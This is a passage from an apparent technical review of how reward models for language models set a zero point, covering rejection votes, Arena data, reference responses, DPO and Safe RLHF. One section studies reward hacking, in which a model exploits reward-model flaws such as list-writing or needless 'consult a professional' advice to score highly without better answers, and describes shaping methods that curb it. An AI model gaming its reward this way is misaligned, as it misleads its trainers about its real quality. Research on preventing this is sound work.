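Calibration cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. Rho and Lee describe the loss in performance as negligible because the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But the system also refused 474 more good responses, about three for every false acceptance it avoided. The average seems to include refused responses, since it would probably have risen if it covered only accepted ones. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after a refusal. An unnecessary refusal may do little harm if a human agent takes over, but it could do more if the customer gets no answer. The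 faster version cut the average running time by over 22% but accepted slightly more bad responses.

The calibration also relies on the reward model's own zero. If the model wrongly scores a fifth of the bad responses to some prompt above zero, that prompt doesn't count as hard, and the calculation leaves out the model's errors on it. The thresholds for large $N$ also depend on very few responses. Even if all 500 prompts had been hard, no more than about 16 of the 75,000 scores would lie above the threshold for 32 samples.

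A more basic limitation is that the simulation gave rejection a reward of zero for every prompt. It therefore did not test whether raters' thresholds vary by prompt, or whether a reward model can learn such thresholds. All the prompts also set the same task. A better test would make the simulated raters stricter on some kinds of prompt, or use real people, and then compare predicted and actual rejection rates on new prompts of each kind. Accuracy on pairs would not be enough, because it doesn't depend on the constant added to each prompt's rewards.

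### How many responses the rater sees

In multinomial logit, adding a response to the menu always lowers the predicted chance that raters reject everything, even if the new response is as bad as the others. If every response has a reward of −1, that chance is 58% with two responses and 25% with eight.

The prediction follows from the assumption that each response gets independent noise, so with more responses, it is more likely that one will happen to appeal to the rater. The assumption may be reasonable for eight different jokes, but it is wrong for eight solutions to an equation that all give the same wrong answer, since a rater who rejects one will reject the rest. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for their setting but note that similar alternatives would need a richer model.

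One such model is the nest from choice surveys, in which the responses become perfect substitutes as the dissimilarity coefficient $\lambda$ approaches 0. Here are the predicted rejection rates when every response has a reward of −1:

| Responses shown | Multinomial logit | Nest with λ = 0.5 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 58% | 66% | 73% |
| 4 | 40% | 58% | 73% |
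| 8 | 25% | 49% | 73% |

A wrong assumption can change the sign of a reward. Suppose 40% of raters reject a response when they see it alone, which gives it a reward of $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$. If the developer shows it with a near copy and 40% still reject both, each gets 30% of the choices and a reward of $\ln(30/40) = -0.29$, so the same response now counts as unacceptable.

A developer can test the assumption by showing raters random selections of one, two, four or eight responses from a fixed pool for each prompt. A model fitted to the menus of two should predict how often raters reject the other menus. With 100 raters seeing menus of eight, the standard error of the rejection rate is about four or five percentage points, small enough to distinguish 25% from 49%. If the predictions fail, the developer can estimate $\lambda$ from the same data or use the menu size that matches the final product,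 which will often be a single response. Rejections could even increase with menu size, as in some of the studies of people who put off a choice. The film-review experiment can't test the assumption, because every simulated rater saw two responses.

### Rebalancing the data

When one outcome is rare, engineers often resample the training data to make the outcomes equally common. Rho and Lee warn against doing this with rejections, because it moves the zero. Let $Q$ be the original share of choices and $H$ the share after resampling, with 0 standing for rejection. The fitted reward becomes

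$$R'(x,y_i) = R(x,y_i) + \ln\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \ln\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}$$

Suppose rejections are 10% of choices and two responses share the rest equally, with 45% each. If the engineer resamples until each outcome has a third of the data, the shift is

$$\ln\frac{0.333}{0.45} - \ln\frac{0.333}{0.10} = -0.30 - 1.20 = -1.50$$

A response with a true reward of 1.50 now gets zero, so it appears borderline acceptable even though raters chose it 4.5 times as often as they rejected every response.

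An engineer who knows the original shares can correct this by subtracting the shift, which here means adding 1.50 to every reward, or by weighting each example by $Q/H$ during training. Weights of 0.3 for rejections and 1.35 for other choices restore the original proportions.

A single correction is enough only if the engineer resampled all prompts together. Suppose raters reject every response to 10% of recipe prompts and 50% of legal prompts, and the engineer resamples so that the outcomes are equally common within each topic. Recipe rewards fall by 1.50 and legal rewards rise by 0.69. A typical response now scores zero in both topics, so the data no longer show that the model is worse at law.

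Rho and Lee recommend treating the rejection rate as information about the language model that wrote the responses. If raters reject very often, the developer should improve that model rather than remove rejections from the data. If they almost never reject, an ordinary comparison model may be good enough to rank the responses.

### "Neither response is valid"

Annotators had already given such answers before Rho and Lee proposed their method, but developers mostly discarded the answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators per prompt to compare two responses. Annotators could choose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or mark "Neither response is valid". They could not call the two responses equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look for small differences.

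The data set codes "neither" as −100, and Wang and colleagues excluded these answers before training. Excluding them is the extreme case of rebalancing, in which $H(0)$ is zero and the shift in the formula is infinite. The remaining data are ordinary comparisons, with no information about the level. This did little harm for their purpose, since they judged reward models on a benchmark that compares responses to the same prompt.

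Including the answers would not necessarily produce a useful threshold either. The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later data set with the same option, reserve "neither" for egregious failures, when both responses deserve a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2. If both merely need improvement, annotators should pick the better one. A reward above zero would then mean roughly "not a complete failure", a much lower standard than "good enough to send to a customer". A developer who plans to pass rejected cases to a human agent should ask raters whether the user would be better off with the agent than with any of the responses.

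### "Both are bad" on public leaderboards

The largest collections of rejections come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. They can pick a winner, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties.

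Leaderboards usually treat a tie and a rejection of both responses alike. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's rating method, counts each as half a win for both models. *CoArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI agents that operate computers, stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it is a judgment of quality, but counts it as a tie in the ratings. The main analysis in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) drops ties and rejections. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's data prepared for measurement research, codes a rejection as 0, the same as a loss.

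Suppose 100 people compare models A and B. Of these, 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 mark both as bad. The four treatments give different results:

| Treatment of "both are bad" | Model A | Model B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | Wins 60% | Wins 40% | 0.41 |
| Dropped | Wins 75% | Wins 25% | 1.10 |
| Loss for both | Average of 0.30 | Average of 0.10 | – |
| Rejection as an alternative at zero | Score of −0.69 | Score of −1.79 | 1.10 |

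Counting a vote against both answers as half a win for each model makes the models look more alike when prompts are hard. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) argues that a draw may reflect the difficulty of the prompt rather than equal skill, and reports that ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions by 1–3%. Dropping these votes may therefore be better for ranking models than counting them as ties. But neither method records that most voters disliked both answers. Coding each rejection as a loss for both models keeps that information in the averages, although the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a comparison that both sides lose.

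In *Human level representation?*, an online forum thread about the leaderboard, one user suggested counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, turned a similar idea into a statistical model some months before Rho and Lee. They imagine a fictitious "bad" model whose score is always zero. For a given prompt, if models A and B have scores $a$ and $b$, then

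$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1+e^a+e^b}, \qquad P(A) = \frac{e^a}{e^a+\lambda e^b+1}$$

The first formula is the same as the rejection probability above. Ties become more common as the tie coefficient $\lambda$ rises. This $\lambda$ is at least 1 and is unrelated to the nest's $\lambda$. Swapping the two models gives the formula for B, and ties get the remaining probability.

Ties need this separate treatment because they take votes away from both models. With $a = 0.69$, $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, A wins 40% of votes, B wins 17%, 25% of votes are "both are bad" and 18% are ties. If an analyst deleted the ties and used the simple log-odds formula, A's score would be $\ln(40/25) = 0.47$ instead of 0.69, and B's would be −0.41 instead of 0, so B would appear unacceptable when it is exactly on the border.

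Frick and colleagues trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict the scores of 130 models from the prompt alone. Because the scores have a zero point, they can be converted into a rough measure of how often a model's answer meets the voter's minimum standard. By this measure, OpenAI's o1 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were about equally reliable at writing suspenseful horror stories, but their reliability differed on arithmetic.

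This comes closer than the film reviews to a test of whether levels vary by prompt, since the voters were real people with their own prompts. But a low score can mean either that the models did badly or that voters expected more, because the votes measure only the difference between quality and expectations. Frick and colleagues also had their system send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 the system took first place on the leaderboard, 25 points above the best single model. This is good evidence for the predicted rankings but not for the zero point, which doesn't affect which model scores highest. Testing the zero point would require comparing predicted and actual rates of "both are bad" on new prompts.

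Newer votes may be harder to use for fixing the zero point. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, voters can continue a conversation with two new models after voting. If the vote was "both are bad", each new model receives one of the rejected answers as context. Those answers could lead to further rejections that are weak evidence about the new models.

### Declining to choose between good responses

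People may also decline to choose because they can't compare the options. A rater might like both a funny wedding speech and a moving one but see no common standard for ranking them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret abstention this way in *DPO Unchained*, a theoretical generalization of direct preference optimization in which the chances of choosing $y$ over $y'$ and $y'$ over $y$ can sum to less than one. The remainder is the chance of abstaining.

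Two of their axioms conflict with reading abstention as "both are bad". One requires that people never abstain when choosing between two copies of the same option, but a rater who rejects bad answers would reject two copies of a bad answer. The other says that if people prefer one option to each of two others and never abstain in those comparisons, they won't abstain between the two others either. But a rater could pick an excellent answer over each of two useless ones, then reject both useless ones when they appear together.

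A skip helps set the zero only if the rater meant that both responses fall below a threshold. If the rater couldn't compare them, the skip gives no information about their level. When an interface has only a "skip" button and the developer treats every skip as a rejection, two excellent speeches that are too different to compare will get low rewards. Separate buttons for "both are bad" and "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem. For existing data, a developer could ask new raters to judge the skipped responses one at a time.

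### Voters become harder to please

Even a clearly worded rejection option may not give a stable zero. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to update. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when voters chose a winner, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

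Fourteen pairs of models received enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the two years. The share of rejections rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with an average of 5.3 months between the early and late votes. Under the formula that Frick and colleagues use, this rise would lower the score of each of two equally good models from 1.00 to 0.50. A reward model trained on votes from both periods would therefore combine votes with different zero points.

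Chen and colleagues found that controlling for language, difficulty and conversation length reduced the monthly rise only to 1.57 points. They could not rule out that the prompts had become harder, because they had no access to them and so could not compare votes on identical questions. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, which they used as a stand-in for an individual voter. Newcomers who arrived later were stricter in their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next vote harsher. These results suggest that standards rise slowly with experience of better AI, though the data can't distinguish higher standards from closer attention to flaws.

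The drift can hide progress. By August 2024, the average model on the site would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 20.6% of all votes, compared with 19.4% at the start.

Because the drift was similar for all models, Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some pairs and subtract it from others. For 18 models with many votes, this reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. The correction keeps an earlier period's standard, which is useful for tracking a model over time. A developer deciding what to show users today may prefer the current, stricter standard.

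They also suggest asking every voter to make a forced choice and to judge acceptability separately, much like dual response in choice surveys. If voters judge the acceptability of each answer, we would also learn whether the losing answer was acceptable, which we can't infer from a vote for the winner.

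## Scoring responses against a fixed reference

Letting raters reject every response requires new judgments from people. A developer who already has a reward model can set a zero without them, by choosing a reference response to each prompt and subtracting its score:

$$s(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

Adding $c(x)$ to every score for the prompt shifts the response's score and the reference's score equally, so their difference stays the same. A response with a score of 1.2 gets +0.7 if the reference scores 0.5, and −0.8 if the reference scores 2.0. In the Bradley–Terry model, these differences are the log-odds of beating the reference, so raters would prefer the response 67% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second.

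Zero now means "as good as the reference", so we can conclude that a response is good only if we know that the reference is good. Subtracting the reference's score doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, and the subtracted score cancels in penalized training. The subtraction matters when a developer compares scores from different prompts, applies a threshold or transforms the scores.

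### Which response to use as the reference

In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts and used the posters' own summaries as references. They shifted the reward model's scores so that these reference summaries averaged zero. The shift is the same for every post, so differences between posts remain. For example, if the reference summaries of two posts score 3 and −3, they already average zero, and the shift leaves the gap of 6 between them. Removing that gap would require subtracting each post's reference score from the scores of all its summaries.

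Human writing can also be a low standard. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred the first three sentences of articles in a news dataset to the reference summaries. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, so a score of zero soon meant a summary was worse than what this model usually wrote.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the starting model's responses as the reference. Before training, they generated several responses to each prompt, scored them and stored the average. During training, they subtracted that average from the score of each new response. They compared this method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged the responses, and people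 decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The new method's wins exceeded its losses by 6 to 28 percentage points on four test sets.

This gain is puzzling, because subtraction does not change the best policy. One possible reason is that subtraction can make training less noisy, so a run of limited length gets closer to the optimum. Another is that Shen and colleagues also divided rewards by their running standard deviation. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 between prompts and 1 within them, or 2.24 overall. Removing the differences between prompts lowers the divisor from 2.24 to 1, so the gaps within a prompt become more than twice as large. If the penalty for leaving the starting policy stays the same, these larger gaps act like a weaker penalty.

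They also argue that subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, but these prompts already have less influence when the raw scores are used. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the reward model misjudges a fifth of good responses and a fifth of bad ones. The expected gap between a good and a bad response is then 0.6 instead of 1, with or without subtraction.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) set a higher standard for helpfulness in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with the starting model and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Assuming the scores were normally distributed, they used the 85th percentile, about one standard deviation above the mean, as the reference score. Like the percentile benchmark for stopping a search, this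 reference can put useless answers above zero.

For harmlessness, their reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". This is close to an outside option, because a model can always refuse, and a refusal means the same thing however well the model writes. It would be a poor reference for helpfulness, since almost any attempt at an answer would be more helpful.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, takes its reference from the model's current responses. As *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so it applies the sum-to-zero normalization to each new group. The resulting scores can guide training, but they can't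 be used to tell whether the model has improved, because every group averages zero.

| Reference | What zero means | What would move the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answer | As good as this person's answer | A different writer |
| Average of stored responses | As good as the starting model's average | A different starting model |
| 85th percentile of stored responses | As good as the starting model's better answers | A different starting model |
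| Stock refusal | As harmless as refusing | A change in how raters see refusals |
| Average of the current group | As good as the model's current average | Every training step |

Some newer systems skip the subtraction and have an AI judge compare two responses directly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open language model, uses verifiers for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, a reasoning model compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates the chance that the response wins. That estimate becomes the reward after a penalty for excessive length.

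The reference can also be temporary. *Writing-Zero* (2025) picks one response at random from the current group and compares the others with it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) explains that the purpose is to save computation. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgments, while comparing 15 of them with the remaining one takes 15. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests the same shortcut. However, the zero then depends on which response is drawn. If the best response is drawn and the judge reports only wins and losses, all the others lose, so the second-best gets the same result as the worst.

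### Why the zero matters after a sigmoid

The sigmoid function turns log-odds into a probability, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If $s$ is a response's score minus the reference's, $\sigma(s)$ is the chance that the response beats the reference. Wang and colleagues train on the logarithm of this chance:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

To derive this, they call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. They want a model that writes what the starting model would write if we kept only its good responses. That means multiplying the starting probability of each response by its chance of being good. Penalized training multiplies the starting probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$ the two factors match when $u$ is the logarithm of that chance. Other values of $\beta$ make the selection stricter or more lenient.

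A constant that was harmless before the transformation now affects what the model learns. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 1 and 0, the reference scores 0, and $\beta = 1$. The table shows how much training multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one when a constant shifts all three scores:

| Constant added | Raw scores | Log-sigmoid without a reference | Log-sigmoid with a reference |
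|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.72 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| +5 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 1.46 |

Without a reference, the model would learn almost nothing from a prompt whose answers happened to get high scores, even if all of them were bad.

The curve also limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart, so the smaller factor seems sensible.

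The transformation also helps when a developer wants responses to be both helpful and harmless. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, and another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The raw log-odds add up to 4.39 for each response. But if the two judgments are independent, the first response has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both qualities, and the second has a 45% chance. Adding the log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the chances for each quality, so it favors the balanced response. As with the Nash product, the result depends on where each zero is set. Lowering the reference for one quality makes that quality easier to satisfy, and training then concentrates on the other.

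In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, training on transformed scores gave higher win rates than training on raw scores at every distance from the starting policy, according to two AI judges. The models also relied less on tricks that the reward model scored highly, such as writing lists or telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts. Using the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than training on raw scores.

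### Sigmoid rewards and reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in the reward model to get high scores without writing better responses. To reduce this, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses $\sigma(s)$ itself as the reward, averaged over one or more references. This reward stays between 0 and 1 and rises fastest at $s = 0$, which is roughly where training begins if the references come from the starting model.

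They trained a model with two billion parameters, Gemma2-2B, using PPO and several ways of changing the reward. Here are some of their results after one pass through the data. The win rates are against the starting model and include a correction for length, and the last column is the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation:

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 50% | 4.56 |
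| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score standardized by its running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid with an 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Reward model averaged from five others | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid with reference responses | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The sigmoid did best, but rescaling between the minimum and maximum came close without any reference responses, so much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the reward within limits. A separate comparison gives better evidence that the reference helps, since sigmoid-like curves had higher win rates with the reference subtracted than without it.

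The weak penalty for leaving the starting policy also contributed to the raw score's near-total failure. The main comparison used a penalty coefficient of 0.005. In another test, Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and this alone improved the win rate. Wang and colleagues tried a range of penalties, which may be one reason the log-sigmoid did better in their experiments.

In tests on other models, the sigmoid prevented a collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B but had less effect on Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse even without it. It also helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it did little to improve the best version of a model found during training. Its main benefit was to keep the model good for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

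The flat ends of the sigmoid can also hinder learning. At $s = 4$, when the response beats the reference 98% of the time, the curve is only a fourteenth as steep as at zero, which discourages reward hacking but also slows real improvement. The curve is equally flat at $s = -4$, so a weak model scored against references from a much stronger one would have little to learn from. The log-sigmoid, by contrast, stays steep for bad responses.

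### The zero in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization scores a response by the log ratio of its new to its starting probability, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. To see which reference this implies, take the logarithm of the earlier formula for the best policy, $\pi^* = \pi_0 e^{r/\beta}/Z$:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

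The method therefore subtracts a kind of average over everything the starting model might write, with extra weight on high rewards. Now write $\hat r$ for its own score, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and calculate the same average for that:

$$\beta \log E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\hat r/\beta}\big] = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \beta \log 1 = 0$$

Rafailov and colleagues describe this as selecting one reward function from all those that differ only by a constant for each prompt. The zero follows from probabilities summing to one, not from any rater's judgment.

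It also depends on $\beta$. In the earlier example, the starting policy gave response A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, with rewards of 2 and 0:

| $\beta$ | Reward level that becomes zero | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.16 | −1.84 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.18 | −0.82 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 1.57 | −0.43 |

The zero is near the starting model's average reward of 0.4 when $\beta$ is large and near the best available reward of 2 when $\beta$ is small. A very rare third response with a reward of 1 would score above zero when $\beta = 1$ but below zero when $\beta = 0.1$, even though its quality is the same. The starting model's responses never score above zero on average, and here their average score is −0.42 when $\beta = 1$.

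Training can even push both responses in a comparison below zero. Suppose each starts with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 6% and the rejected one to 2%. With $\beta = 1$ their scores are −0.51 and −1.61. The model fits the rater's choice better than before, because the gap has grown from 0 to 1.10, while 12 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that the rater never saw. (Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from labels on single responses, compares the same log ratio with a different reference point.)

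*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) explains that a developer can estimate the implied reference from samples if the rewards are known. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta = 1$. If the starting model solves 10% of attempts at a problem, the reference is 0.16 and a correct answer scores 0.84. If it solves 80%, the reference is 0.86 and a correct answer scores 0.14. Both answers earn the same reward, so the difference in score reflects how hard the problem was for the starting model.

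A much cruder method is to subtract the score of one human-written answer, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as essentially a single-sample estimate of this reference. Even a sample from the starting policy would give an estimate of 2 or 0 in the example of A and B, where the correct value at $\beta = 1$ is 0.82.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids estimating $Z$ by replacing each response's reward with the share of the starting model's responses that it beats. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so $Z$ is always $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. With $\beta = 1$, a response must beat 54% of the starting model's responses to score above zero. Zero therefore marks the same rank on every prompt, but the quality of a response at that rank can differ between prompts.

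Developers can also move the zero by changing the reference policy. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the training methods for Kimi K1.5 and K2 use the current policy as the reference, and some other methods replace the reference periodically. Suppose a response's probability rises from 1% to 10% before developers replace the reference, and to 20% afterward. With $\beta = 1$, the response then scores 3.0 against the original reference but 0.69 against the new one.

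*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) applies the log ratio to the individual steps of an AI agent's work. For an optimal policy, the ratio measures how much the value of an action exceeds the value of the agent's current situation. If every action leads to the same failure, every action scores zero, so a score of zero does not mean that the agent is doing well.

### Testing every model against one baseline

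Developers use the same idea to compare whole models. In the benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares each model's responses with those of one baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. A win rate of 50% corresponds to zero on the log-odds scale.

A leaderboard can instead compare many pairs of models and pin one model's rating, for example at 1,000. Ratings often use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Pinning the same model at 1,200 would add 200 to every rating but would not change the ranking or any predicted win rate. If the pinned model does unusually badly in the sample, all the others look better relative to it, but the gaps between them need not change.

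Testing only against a baseline is riskier, because the choice of baseline can change the ranking. This can happen even if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly on every prompt. Suppose model A has a utility of 1 on each of two prompts, and model B has 3 on one and −1 on the other:

| Baseline's utility on both prompts | A's average win rate | B's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 61% |
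| 4 | 5% | 14% |

Both models have an average utility of 1. The consistent model scores higher against the weak baseline, and the occasionally excellent model scores higher against the strong one.

Real judges add further inconsistencies. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked models on AlpacaEval's prompts 20 times, using a different one of 20 models as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and an average of 61% had the same rank in any two. This is a strict test, since two nearly equal models can easily swap places.

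They also looked for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4–8% of prompts produced inconsistent preferences among the three models compared. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21–23% did. Averaging over all prompts removed the cycles but not the smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

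Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena to 96.4%, from an already fairly high 95.0% with a single baseline. They also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons and matches models of similar strength.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Very strong and very weak models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from all pairs. Using OpenAI's o3 gave a correlation of only 0.82, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, and a prompt on which every model loses can't help to rank them.

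They calculate that detecting a 55% to 45% advantage of one model over another takes 617 prompts on which the two models get different results against the baseline. Getting that many would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the baseline. Even the most informative baseline would need about 1,010, which is more than the benchmark contains.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a middling baseline, or a natural one if it exists, such as the older version of a method that a developer wants to improve. They add that the baseline must change as models improve. Each change moves the zero, so if the new baseline beats the old one 73% of the time, every model's log-odds should fall by 1, and a win rate of 62% becomes 38%. An analyst can add the 1 back to compare old and new results, but this correction is only as reliable as the comparison between the two baselines, and errors can build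 up over several changes.

### Unequal references and errors in their scores

To compare scores from different prompts, a developer needs references that are equally good and that the reward model scores accurately. Let $u$ be the true utility and $e(x)$ the amount by which the reward model overrates the reference, apart from any constant it adds to every response to the prompt. If the other scores are accurate, subtraction gives

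$$s(x,y) = u(x,y) - u(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - e(x)$$

The last two terms are the same for every response to the prompt, so they can't change the ranking within it. But they can differ between prompts, just as $c(x)$ did. Suppose both references below have a true utility of 1, and the reward model overrates the one for the first prompt by 0.8:

| Response | True utility | Correct score | Score with the error |
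|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, A | 2.0 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| First prompt, B | 1.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Second prompt, C | 1.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Second prompt, D | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

A still scores higher than B, and C still scores higher than D, so a test on pairs from the same prompt would not detect the error. But C now outranks A, and a developer who kept only responses scoring above zero would discard B and keep D, even though D is worse. The same numbers would be correct if an expert had written the first reference and its true utility were 1.8.

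Using more references reduces random error. If the scores of the starting model's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 16 has a standard error of 0.25. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the references share, but the mistake cancels if it changes the response's score by the same amount. For example, if the reward model overrates everything about cooking equally, the error cancels when a recipe is compared with other recipes. If the reward model overrates lists and only the newly trained model writes them, the error remains.

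Subtracting the reference's score can also discard useful information about a prompt's level, as it did in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test on a mixed pool. References of known and equal quality would avoid this, but the developer would need people to judge responses to different prompts on a common scale to find them.

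## Labels of acceptable and unacceptable

Raters can also judge one response at a time, as when a user clicks "thumbs up" or a safety reviewer marks an answer as harmful. These labels don't depend on which other responses the rater saw, so they avoid the problem of menu size.

Suppose rater $a$ calls a response acceptable when its utility plus noise exceeds $t_a$, the rater's acceptability threshold. If the noise follows a logistic curve, then

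$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \sigma\big(u(x,y)-t_a\big)$$

Labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can be modeled with the Bradley–Terry model, using a threshold in place of the second response's utility. If 73% of a response's labels are "acceptable", its utility is about 1 above the threshold. Adding 5 to every utility and every threshold changes none of these probabilities, so the labels determine only the difference between utility and threshold.

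Setting the threshold to zero therefore places the zero point at the raters' standard. If a developer replaces these raters with others whose threshold is 2 higher, the same response gets 27% approval and a score of −1.

Labels are less useful than comparisons for ranking good responses. Two responses with utilities 3 and 4 above the threshold are approved 95% and 98% of the time, while the better one wins a direct comparison 73% of the time. This is a reason to collect both labels and comparisons.

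### Safe RLHF's cost model

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on both comparisons and labels. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and privacy violation. The workers then ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

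An ordinary reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A second model, the cost model, learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Its score $C(x,y)$ rises with harmfulness, and a score above zero means "harmful". For a pair in which workers ranked $y_a$ as more harmful than $y_b$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_a)-C(x,y_b)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\ell_a C(x,y_a)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\ell_b C(x,y_b)\big)$$

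where $\ell$ is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the other two penalize a cost on the wrong side of zero. Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with a virtual response that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of zero. Nobody has to write this response.

Here is the loss for a harmful response and a safe one, before and after adding 2 to both costs:

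| Term | Costs of 2 and −1 | Costs of 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Label of the harmful response | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Label of the safe response | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Total | 0.49 | 1.38 |

Adding a constant to every cost changes the label terms but not the comparison term. In the second and third of three training rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of each cost, which pulls all costs toward zero.

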